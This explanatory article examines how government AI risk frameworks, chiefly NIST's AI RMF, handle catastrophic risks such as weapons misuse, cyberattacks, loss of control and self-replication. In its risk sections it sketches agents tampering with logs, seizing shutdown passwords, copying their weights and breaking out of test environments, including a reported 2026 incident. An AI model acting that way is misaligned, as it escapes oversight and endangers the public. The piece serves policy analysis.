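# How government AI risk frameworks treat catastrophic and frontier risks

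## Government risk frameworks and the extreme risks of AI

A government AI risk framework is a public body's guidance on how organisations should find, assess and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build, buy or use. Most frameworks describe a process that covers who is responsible for a system, what to find out before it goes into service, how to test it and what to do when it fails. Most are also voluntary. The best known is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

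The frameworks cover unfair decisions, leaks of personal data and wrong answers at length. They give much less space to extreme risks, which could cause very large and possibly irreversible harm to society. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that take down essential services, and AI systems that people cannot stop or that copy themselves from computer to computer. Such risks come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies build these models, whereas a general framework is meant for anyone who uses AI for any purpose.

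### Frameworks, laws and standards

NIST wrote the AI RMF for "AI actors", the people and organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, in any sector and of any size. For example, the risk manager at a hospital that wants software to read scans might use the framework to decide what to ask the vendor. Governments also write frameworks for their own inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote its November 2026 framework for bank examiners to use when evaluating how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). A bank will probably find that document harder to ignore than the AI RMF, because examiners will use it to evaluate the bank.

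Organisations face no penalty for neglecting the AI RMF, and those that adopt it may use only parts of it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the recommended outcomes, lets users choose among them according to their resources. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 is a law that puts duties on the developers of the largest models, with fines for those who neglect them.

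A technical standard can also be voluntary, but it states requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether an organisation meets them. Auditors certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The AI RMF defines a process rather than a fixed set of controls, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page on software quality. Two organisations can therefore both follow it and end up with quite different safeguards.

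A framework gains force when a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review mandated by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, found that AI risk management was still largely voluntary in early 2026. It also found that a small number of jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

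### The NIST framework in outline

Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the institute drafted the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST published it in January 2023.

The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions. In *govern*, an organisation writes policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff. In *map*, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, then makes an initial decision on whether to proceed. In *measure*, it tests the system before release and regularly afterwards. In *manage*, it acts on the results by ranking the risks, putting resources into the worst of them and keeping the means to switch a system off. *Govern* applies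 throughout the other three, and NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist.

The aim of these steps is trustworthy AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It does its job accurately and consistently ("valid and reliable"). It is safe, and it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps ("secure and resilient"). Somebody is responsible for it, and people who deal with it can get information about it ("accountable and transparent"). People can understand how it works and what its outputs mean ("explainable and interpretable"). It protects privacy, and it is fair, which includes managing harmful bias. Validity and reliability are the base for the rest, because a system that does not do its job is not trustworthy even if it protects privacy or is easy to explain.

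Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) prescribes no specific types of risk. NIST also doesn't set how much risk is too much. Organisations define their own risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to bear to reach their aims, unless a law or sector guideline already does so. NIST does give "catastrophic risks" as one ground for halting development, but concedes that using the framework will not by itself provide the right incentives.

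NIST is now revising the text. A notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) cites the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice mentions no additions on extreme risks. Recent US documents also call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), which an order of 29 September 2026 made the government's official term. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though the AI RMF keeps its name.

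### Four extreme risks

CBRN misuse is the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppose a small group has money and a grudge but little laboratory experience. Over some months, its members describe their failed attempts to a capable model, which explains what went wrong each time, and they eventually release a pathogen in a crowded city. Chin breaks such a case into a hazard (a model with CBRN capabilities), an event (the release) and a consequence (mass injury and death). The capability counts as the hazard because it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge of biology also serves medical research.

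A large-scale cyberattack hits more targets than an ordinary break-in, or more important ones. For example, an attacker might use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to search the control software that a dozen power companies share. The agents could find a flaw, write code to exploit it, and cut the electricity to several regions on the same winter night. Parts of this already happen. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI.

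Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Official definitions vary, but *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announces the first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives a similar one. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal (one the system's makers did not want), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. For instance, a company might let AI agents run its data centres to speed up research. If the agents had picked up an unwanted goal in training and learned that monitoring interfered with it, they might tamper with the logs. By the time the engineers noticed, the agents could hold the passwords needed for a shutdown.

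Autonomous replication is when an AI system copies itself and obtains the resources to keep running without human permission. An agent could send its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rented server, pay the rent with stolen money, and start new copies as fast as investigators shut down the old ones. People can lose control of a system without replication, since one that never leaves its data centre can still lock them out. But replication removes the last resort of shutting down a single known machine.

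### How extreme risks differ from everyday ones

The table compares these four with the three kinds of harm that fill most of the frameworks.

| Risk | Size of harm | Can people undo it? | Who bears it | Cases on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Modest per decision, large in sum | Often, by a new decision or compensation | Applicants, patients, defendants, often from one group | Many |
| Privacy breach | One person to millions | Partly; leaked data stays leaked | The people in the data | Many |
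| Unreliability | Nuisance to death | The fault yes, an injury not always | Users and those who rely on them | Many |
| CBRN misuse | Up to mass casualties | No | The public, possibly in many countries | Mainly test results |
| Large-scale cyberattack | One network to essential services | Mostly, at high cost | The victim and everyone who depends on it | AI-assisted attacks, yes |
| Loss of control | Unclear; no obvious ceiling | Perhaps not | Potentially anyone | Since 2026, incidents that people halted |
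| Autonomous replication | Depends on what the copies do | Hard once copies spread | Owners of hijacked computers, then anyone | Mainly laboratory tests |

The categories in the table overlap. Wrong medical advice can kill, and a biased system used across a whole country may do more harm in a decade than a failed chemical weapons attack. Extreme risks differ from the others in their worst case. A bank that finds bias in its lending can correct the model, reopen the files and estimate the damage from thousands of past decisions. A pandemic cannot be corrected this way, and it could exceed all earlier AI harms combined. Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order.

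When a framework lets organisations set their own risk tolerance, it matters who would be harmed, because the victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in the developer's decision. Chin distinguishes risks that affect only those directly involved from risks that also affect others, but puts CBRN risks in the first group. That is hard to reconcile with the mass casualties they could cause.

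Evidence on whether cases exist has changed quickly. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence is indirect. Bengio and colleagues report no attack, but in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back. The same review, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

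In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held that Bengio's three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that framing. They argue that the breach was a failure of corporate oversight, and that talk of "loss of control" makes a matter of liability seem like a technical mystery.

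The two readings conflict less than their tone suggests. The panel says the immediate lesson is that cybersecurity has been neglected, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. People did stop the agents, so the incident falls well short of the scenario with the lost passwords. But governments can no longer justify leaving the risk out of their frameworks by saying that nothing like it has ever happened.

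### Five questions for judging coverage

A search for the word "catastrophic" in a framework shows little about what the framework would change. Five questions get further:

1. Does the framework name the risk? General words such as "safety" or "misuse" leave each reader to decide whether a nerve agent falls under them.
2. Does it define the risk, so that two readers would agree on whether a given case counts?
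3. Does it attach an action, such as a particular test or a report to the government?
4. Does it set a threshold, a stated level of risk or capability at which the action must follow?
5. Does it oblige anyone to act?

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. That formula applies to a pandemic as well as to a loan, but only once somebody has put the pandemic on the list of events to assess. A company whose product answers billing questions may never list a pandemic, and for most companies that is reasonable. It is not reasonable for the developer of the underlying model, but the advice in the general framework is the same for both.

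The questions also come apart. A law can oblige a company to assess a risk without any threshold, and a company can set itself a strict threshold that no law requires. Naming a risk, in particular, achieves very little alone. Take an invented clause:

> Organisations should consider the full range of risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control, as appropriate to their context.

The sentence passes the first question because it names loss of control, and a government that added it to its framework could truthfully say that the framework addresses this risk. But it does not define the term, so one reader may think of a chatbot that ignores an instruction and another of agents that have seized a data centre. "Consider" is not an action that anyone could check, and a ten-minute discussion at a meeting would satisfy it. No finding, however alarming, would trigger a further step. The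 words "should" and "as appropriate" also leave an organisation free to do nothing.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, passes three of the five tests. It came out in October, three months after the Hugging Face breach. It names and defines a "control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It recommends that developers restrict agents' network access, watch the channels through which an agent could copy model weights, build ways to terminate agents quickly, and notify the government of incidents. But it leaves each organisation to draw up its own scale of severity, and all ten practices are voluntary.

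Outsiders can assess a framework only if they can read it. In August 2026, Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not releasing it to the public.

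## What the NIST framework says about catastrophic risk

The AI RMF is public, unlike the White House framework, and uses the word "catastrophic" once, in section 1.2.3, on how to rank risks. NIST writes there that if an AI system has "unacceptable negative risk levels", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" and resume only once the risks are "sufficiently managed". It gives three examples of such levels: a significant negative impact is about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

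The NIST framework's instruction to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present is strong for a voluntary document. Because it covers development as well as release, a company that followed it would halt a training run, not just postpone a launch. It also applies before anyone has been harmed. Whether it would ever stop a project depends on who decides that a catastrophic risk is present, and how they decide.

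### Who decides, and by what test

The organisation itself decides when to stop work on an AI system. The sentence on stopping does not identify who decides, but the previous sentence refers to risks "which the organization determines to be highest", and the framework makes executives responsible for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3). It gives no regulator or government laboratory a role in the decision. NIST does recommend that regular assessments involve internal experts other than the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors" (Measure 1.3), but the "or" allows a company to meet that recommendation with its own staff.

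NIST doesn't define "catastrophic" by number of deaths, amount of damage or any other measure, and doesn't explain when a risk counts as "present". The second gap is probably larger. If risk combines probability and magnitude, any probability above zero means some risk of catastrophe is present. Read literally, the sentence would require a developer to stop even if it put the chance of its model contributing to a pandemic at one in a billion. NIST almost certainly didn't mean this, since it warns in the same section that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

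Under the looser reading, a catastrophic risk is present once the organisation judges it too likely to accept. Two companies could therefore act differently on the same evidence and both follow the framework. For example, if both get the same worrying result when testing whether their models help novices grow a dangerous virus, one might halt its project while the other releases its model, reasoning that an attacker would still struggle to obtain the virus.

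The NIST framework has no deadline for a company to decide whether to stop developing or deploying an AI system, and no default that applies if the company never decides. Nobody outside the company is assigned to notice that it hasn't decided. A company that does stop also decides for itself when it has managed the risks "sufficiently" to start again.

### The stop rule and risk tolerance

In the previous section, 1.2.2, NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so organisations mostly set their own. This is hard to reconcile with the stop rule, which tells every organisation that catastrophic risks are unacceptable and so prescribes a tolerance for the most severe risks.

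The first half of the sentence can be reconciled with the earlier passages if NIST sets what must follow from an unacceptable risk and each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable. The examples don't fit this reading because they make no reference to anyone's tolerance. For instance, a company might accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for a very large profit. A model with that level of risk would be within the company's tolerance, but under NIST's third example the company should stop. The text has no rule for which prevails.

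The company's risk tolerance will probably override the stop rule, because the company also has to decide what "catastrophic" means. The two passages are then consistent, but only because the rule no longer restrains a company that doesn't already want to stop.

NIST writes that "there may be contexts where a risk management framework is not yet readily applicable" as long as nobody has settled how to specify risk tolerances for AI. It doesn't name any such contexts, but frontier AI would be an obvious candidate.

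### How the wording changed in 2022

The first draft of the framework, from March 2022, did not contain the word "catastrophic", but it had a section on risk thresholds, which NIST defined as values that trigger "a response, action, or escalation". Some thresholds would mark unacceptable risks, which would raise the question of whether anyone should design, develop or deploy the system "at all". NIST declined to set any thresholds itself.

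That draft also listed an outcome missing from the final version, that the system's benefits outweigh its risks. It suggested that an independent third party should ideally make this judgement, or else experts who had not been the system's front-line developers.

The stop rule first appeared in the second draft, of August 2022. NIST then changed it in several places before publication.

| | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
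|---|---|---|
| Section | Risk tolerance | Risk prioritization |
| When it applies | "In some cases" of "the highest risk" | "In cases" of "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| The three situations | A complete list | Examples, after "such as" |
| Imminent impacts that count | "negative impacts" | "significant negative impacts" |
| Work may resume once risks are | "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" |

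Some of these changes strengthen the rule. Removing "some" makes it apply generally, and adding "such as" lets it cover dangers outside the three situations. "Unacceptable" is also a better criterion than "highest", because even a company whose products are all low-risk, such as spelling checkers, has a highest risk.

The last change weakens the passage. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but NIST's options for responding to high-priority risks also include transferring them (for example, to an insurer) and accepting them. On a strict reading, a company could satisfy the final wording by formally accepting the risk that had made it stop. NIST probably did not intend this, but the text does not rule it out.

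NIST may have moved the stop rule to another section simply in response to a comment on its second draft. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade had objected that prioritisation follows from measuring risks, not from tolerance. The final version covers prioritisation and tolerance in separate sections, so the stop rule no longer sits directly below the statement that NIST prescribes no tolerance, though the rule and the statement remain in tension.

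### Other passages that bear on extreme risk

In the executive summary, NIST (2023) writes that AI risks can be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact. The framework's scope therefore includes unlikely disasters that affect a whole society, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, had asked for. But the list only classifies risks, and NIST gives no advice specifically for those that are both low-probability and high-impact.

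Section 3.2, on safety, goes a little further. NIST borrows its definition from an international standard, which says AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. An epidemic is clearly such a state, but a developer would normally define the conditions by the system's expected use, which excludes asking a chatbot for help with a nerve agent. NIST mentions misuse only in the next section, on security, where it notes in passing that resilience covers "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model or its data.

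In a sentence added to the safety section after the August draft, NIST gives top priority to dangers that could kill or badly injure people, and asks organisations to manage these with the greatest care. This is the framework's highest class of risk, and it includes both CBRN misuse and a warehouse robot that could break someone's arm. NIST also cites transport and healthcare as models for managing safety, and recommends documenting risks on the basis of past incidents, which suits machines that fail often enough to leave a record.

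Another passage could draw organisations' attention away from extreme risks. In section 1.2.3, just after the stop rule, NIST suggests which systems to examine first. Systems that are trained on sensitive data such as personal information, or whose outputs affect people, may deserve a higher initial priority than systems that interact only with other computer systems and are trained on data that is not sensitive. This ordering makes sense if the main worries are privacy and bias, but it would put an AI agent that maintains servers in a data centre, and deals only with other software, near the bottom of the list. Such an agent could tamper with logs or copy itself to another machine. NIST does add that systems with no human users can still have safety implications downstream, and that organisations should reassess their priorities regularly.

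### A dangerous finding, taken through the Core

The Core lists its numbered outcomes in four tables, one for each function. Suppose a developer's testers suspect that a new model could help untrained people grow a dangerous virus, and no established test measures how much it would help.

The developer first records the likelihood and magnitude of "each identified impact" (Map 5.1). NIST suggests basing these estimates on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. The developer can easily describe the magnitude as enormous but has almost no basis for estimating the likelihood. Map 5.1 would not apply if the testers had never raised their suspicion, because nobody would have identified the impact.

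The next step is measurement, which should begin with the most significant risks. The developer should document any risks that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1), and it should consider ways of tracking risks that are difficult to measure or have no metric yet (Measure 3.2). Elsewhere in the framework, NIST says that the inability to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low, so a developer can't take the lack of a test as reassurance. But the developer has no duty to be more cautious either, because Measure 1.1 calls only for it to document the risks it doesn't measure.

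Before deployment, the developer should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" (Measure 2.6), a tolerance the developer itself determined earlier (Map 1.5). The developer then decides whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1). Manage 1.1 is the closest thing in the Core to the stop rule, but it doesn't specify which findings should lead the developer to stop.

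If the project goes ahead, the developer ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods" (Manage 1.2). The last criterion could push an extreme risk down the ranking because nobody knows how to reduce it. NIST then lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a high-priority risk, with no exception for catastrophes (Manage 1.3). The developer should also document the remaining risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users (Manage 1.4), but most of the people an epidemic would infect are in neither group.

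The outcomes on switching systems off come closer to addressing loss of control. An organisation should have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so (Manage 2.4). It should also be able to retire systems safely (Govern 1.7). These are sensible precautions against any malfunction, but they rely on the system staying where it is and doing nothing to prevent the shutdown. NIST does not suggest checking whether shutdown would still work if an agent had obtained the administrators' passwords or started a copy of itself elsewhere.

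The sentence about catastrophic risks appears in Part 1, which explains the ideas behind the framework, not in the Core's tables. A company working from the Core could go through every outcome without seeing the word "catastrophic".

### Words that occur and words that do not

Counting words by hand gives a rough idea of which topics the framework emphasizes. The count covers the executive summary through the last appendix, including headings and captions but not the table of contents or text inside figures. It groups different forms of a word together, but does not count "safeguard" as a form of "safe".

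| Word and its variants | Occurrences in NIST's AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Bias | 34 |
| Privacy | About 30 |
| Safe, safety | 21 |
| Fair, unfair | 14 |
| Reliable, unreliable | 13 |
| Catastrophic | 1 |
| Misuse | 1 |
| Weapon, nuclear, biological, existential, replication, "loss of control" | 0 |

The ratios are only a rough guide to the framework's priorities. A hand count can be off by one or two, and some of the counted uses are incidental. Several uses of "bias" refer to the cognitive biases of people who work with AI, and some uses of "privacy" are in the titles of other documents. One instruction to halt development may also matter more than a dozen mentions of fairness.

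Counting words can also miss a subject that appears under another name. In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST lists the difficulty of predicting failures from "emergent properties" of large pre-trained models. It also mentions "security abuses enabled by AI systems", which earlier guidance did not cover adequately. That phrase would include AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The AI RMF does not name weapons, loss of control or autonomous replication, and no passage describes any of them closely enough for a reader new to the subject to recognise it.

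The framework gets a clear yes on only one of the five questions for judging coverage, because it attaches a drastic action to catastrophic risk. It names catastrophic risk only as a general category, without defining it or mentioning any of the four extreme risks. It sets no threshold beyond the word "present". The framework is voluntary, so it does not require anyone to stop.

### The case for a general text

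NIST wrote its framework for AI risks in general rather than for extreme risks in particular. According to the principles at the end of the framework, it should suit any AI technology and any sector, and should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". In the first draft, NIST explained that it wanted to respond to new risks as they emerged "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". A list fixed in January 2023 might well have left out the risk of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, whereas a general procedure can cover it.

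NIST's definition of risk can also cover catastrophic dangers even if the framework doesn't name them, because it includes the magnitude of harm and counts harm to society and the planet as well as to individuals. A one in 10,000 chance of a virus killing five million people amounts to 500 expected deaths, far more than most faulty products could cause. A developer that did this calculation honestly would put that danger at the top of its list.

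So the framework gives developers who already worry about extreme risks a workable procedure for addressing them, but it contains little that would persuade other developers to worry.

NIST was specific about other risks. It divided bias into three categories and gave it a section and an outcome of its own (Measure 2.11). Privacy and environmental impact also have their own outcomes. A line on dangerous capabilities would have been no more prescriptive than these, so NIST's wish to stay general also doesn't fully explain why the framework leaves them out.

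NIST intended other documents to supply the detail. The main one is the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion that suggests practical steps for achieving the outcomes in the Core. The first draft, published in August 2022, covered only the govern and map functions. NIST says it released the first complete version on 30 March 2023, about two months after the framework. The Playbook is easier to change than the framework. NIST planned to consider comments on it twice a year, but set 2028 as the latest date for a formal review of the AI RMF. The Playbook is also voluntary, and organisations can choose which suggestions to follow, so it can make the framework's advice more precise but can't make "should cease" a requirement.

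The framework can also be adapted to one sector or technology through a profile. In 2023, NIST gave hiring and fair housing as examples. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, addressed to the operators who use AI there and not to the companies that develop frontier models.

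## Risk to an organisation and risk to society

NIST's AI RMF starts from the organisation that uses it, and even its profiles are based on that organisation's risk tolerance. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risks of any kind. That definition, "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", does not mention anyone outside the organisation.

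*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) explains that in ISO 31000 a risk can be any deviation, good or bad, from what an organisation expects or wants to achieve. For a shipping company, both a storm and a fall in fuel prices are risks in this sense. NIST defines risk differently, counting harm to society and the planet, but it keeps ISO 31000's account of what risk management is for.

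The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative on AI standards, groups the AI RMF with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 as taking the organisation's perspective. It contrasts them with product-safety approaches, such as the European Union's AI Act, in which risk means the harm a product can do to individuals and society. A toymaker that follows product-safety rules asks whether a toy could choke a child. If it manages risk from the organisation's perspective, it also asks how much of that risk the company can accept.

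For most products the two questions lead to similar precautions, because a company whose product chokes a child faces lawsuits, a recall and lost customers. The precautions differ when the company doesn't bear the consequences of the harm. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide to run the risk. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, most risk management techniques evolved to protect one person or company, whereas society at large would suffer if a terrorist used an AI system to develop a bioweapon. The article recommends learning from environmental risk management, which often deals with externalities.

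### The argument and a worked example

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation that uses the framework sets its own risk tolerance.
2. The harm from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders.
3. A firm cannot lose more than it owns.
4. So a firm that follows the framework faithfully may accept a risk that society would refuse.

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms AI causes. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that a company's liability is in practice usually limited to what it can pay. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay its victims in full.

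Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. It could halve that chance by buying a $500 million safeguard.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $5 trillion | At most $50 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $5 billion | At most $50 million |
| Saving per year from the safeguard | $2.5 billion | At most $25 million |
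| Time to recover $500 million, paid once | About ten weeks | At least 20 years |

The safeguard is a poor investment for the firm, even though its benefit to society is clearly much greater than its cost. If it cost $500 million a year, the firm would never recover the money, while society would still gain five times that amount.

A firm's limited assets also distort its choice between safeguards. Suppose another measure cut the damage from a disaster from $5 trillion to $500 billion without changing its probability, for instance by helping hospitals detect an outbreak sooner. Society's expected losses would fall by $4.5 billion a year, but the firm would save nothing because either disaster would ruin it.

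The firm could honestly document the full $5 trillion as the magnitude of the impact, compare the risk with its own tolerance, and still proceed. The instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present would prevent this only if the firm took it literally.

### What the example leaves out

The firm's expected loss is $50 million if courts would make it pay everything it has. Victims of a pandemic might struggle to prove that a particular model had helped the attacker, so the expected loss could be much lower.

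Insurance would add little to what victims could recover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. That would raise the money available to victims in the example from 1% of the harm to 1.4%. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which account for much of what people fear from advanced AI. US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of capital in reserve, less than a quarter of the harm in the example.

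An insurer could still help by demanding precautions before covering the firm. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants governments to require a few large developers to carry catastrophe insurance, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly.

Concern for its reputation gives a firm a reason to avoid accidents it would survive. Reputation matters less for a disaster that would bankrupt the firm anyway. Some of the reputational damage would also fall on competitors. Trout compares this to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania, which hurt the whole nuclear industry.

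The example also ignores the staff's own safety, which is probably its most serious omission. An engineered virus could kill the firm's executives and their families, and limited liability would not protect them from that. But fear for their own lives will make them more careful only if they believe in the danger, and Trout considers overconfidence common in a young industry full of startups.

### Can law or outside opinion set the tolerance?

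Organisations do not set their own risk tolerance where a law or sector guideline already sets it. The first outcome in NIST's Core is that organisations understand and manage their legal requirements (Govern 1.1). If a law capped the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000, the firm in the example could not accept 1 in 1,000 and still follow the framework.

Where no rule sets a risk tolerance, NIST asks organisations to define a "reasonable" one but does not explain what would make a tolerance unreasonable. Legislators have begun to put duties on frontier developers, but requiring a developer to publish a safety plan does not limit how much risk it may take.

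Courts might set a limit on acceptable risk after the fact. Barrett and colleagues suggest that courts and insurers may expect developers to use the AI RMF as part of taking due care. That expectation could also protect a careless firm, which could argue in court that it had followed official guidance and stayed within the risk tolerance it had set for itself.

Outside opinion is another possible check. NIST recommends that organisations collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that built the system (Govern 5.1), and that they have staff who regularly seek it (Map 5.2). It also lists advocacy groups and affected communities as a separate audience for the framework, who can help set boundaries for how AI operates. But their role is to inform the organisations that make the decisions. NIST recommends consulting affected communities on assessments only "as necessary per organizational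 risk tolerance" (Measure 1.3), so a firm that tolerates more risk has less need to consult the people who would bear that risk.

NIST's definition of risk includes society and the planet, so a firm can't leave the $5 trillion out of its assessment on the ground that the money isn't its own, but the definition doesn't make the firm bear any more of the loss. NIST also quotes an international standard on an organisation's responsibility for its effects on society, which may persuade managers who already accept that responsibility.

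### Are AI companies too rich for the argument?

Some developers have net assets worth far more than $50 billion. Trout used financial figures from 2025 to test whether frontier companies could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups could not, although investors might have rescued OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures for the startups are already out of date.

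Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers will cover, not because a catastrophe would cost that much. A $5 trillion loss would be many times the net assets of any of these companies. The premise that a firm cannot lose more than it owns therefore holds for the worst cases, even if it matters little for a $20 billion accident at Microsoft.

A stronger objection is that limited assets may not explain much of what developers do. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout thinks not, and was surprised to conclude this, having named limited assets as the main problem in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. This is only a thought experiment, but it seems right about people who believe they are deciding the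 future of humanity. If so, ensuring that developers can pay for a disaster would not be enough to make them careful.

### Risks that no single organisation creates

Trout puts more weight on competition for market share. Competition makes AI safer in some respects, because customers want reliable products. A company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win business from its rivals, but it would gain no such advantage from making a pandemic less likely, since few customers would notice a one in 1,000 risk falling to one in 2,000. It would still bear the cost and the delay, and its rivals could use much of its safety research for free.

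Startups also risk losing their investors if they fall behind, and their managers will probably worry about that more than about a disaster that may never happen. Kolt likewise describes strong pressure on leading laboratories to outpace their competitors regardless of the social consequences.

Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence than the reports because it measures researchers' opinions about priorities, not companies' spending.

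Risks also add up across developers. If ten firms each ran an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, society would face an annual risk of about 1 in 100, even if each firm stayed within its own tolerance. A race makes this worse, because each firm can reason that its restraint would achieve little while the other nine carry on. The outcomes in NIST's Core cover one organisation and its suppliers, partners and users, but not the total risk from several developers or how one company's release affects its rivals' precautions.

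### What developers commit to in their own frameworks

Frontier developers have written their own safety frameworks, which deal specifically with catastrophic risks. If the critics are wrong about incentives, these frameworks should contain firm limits that the companies chose for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

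The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups:

- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the company's risk tolerance and the thresholds derived from it.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks on whether they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

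A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not address it and 100% if the framework met the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" act scored higher than a statement that it "may" act.

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
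| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
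| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which draws on industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the six researchers had also helped to write that benchmark, and SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The last row is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a company could score three times the median by copying the best commitment its peers had already made on each criterion.

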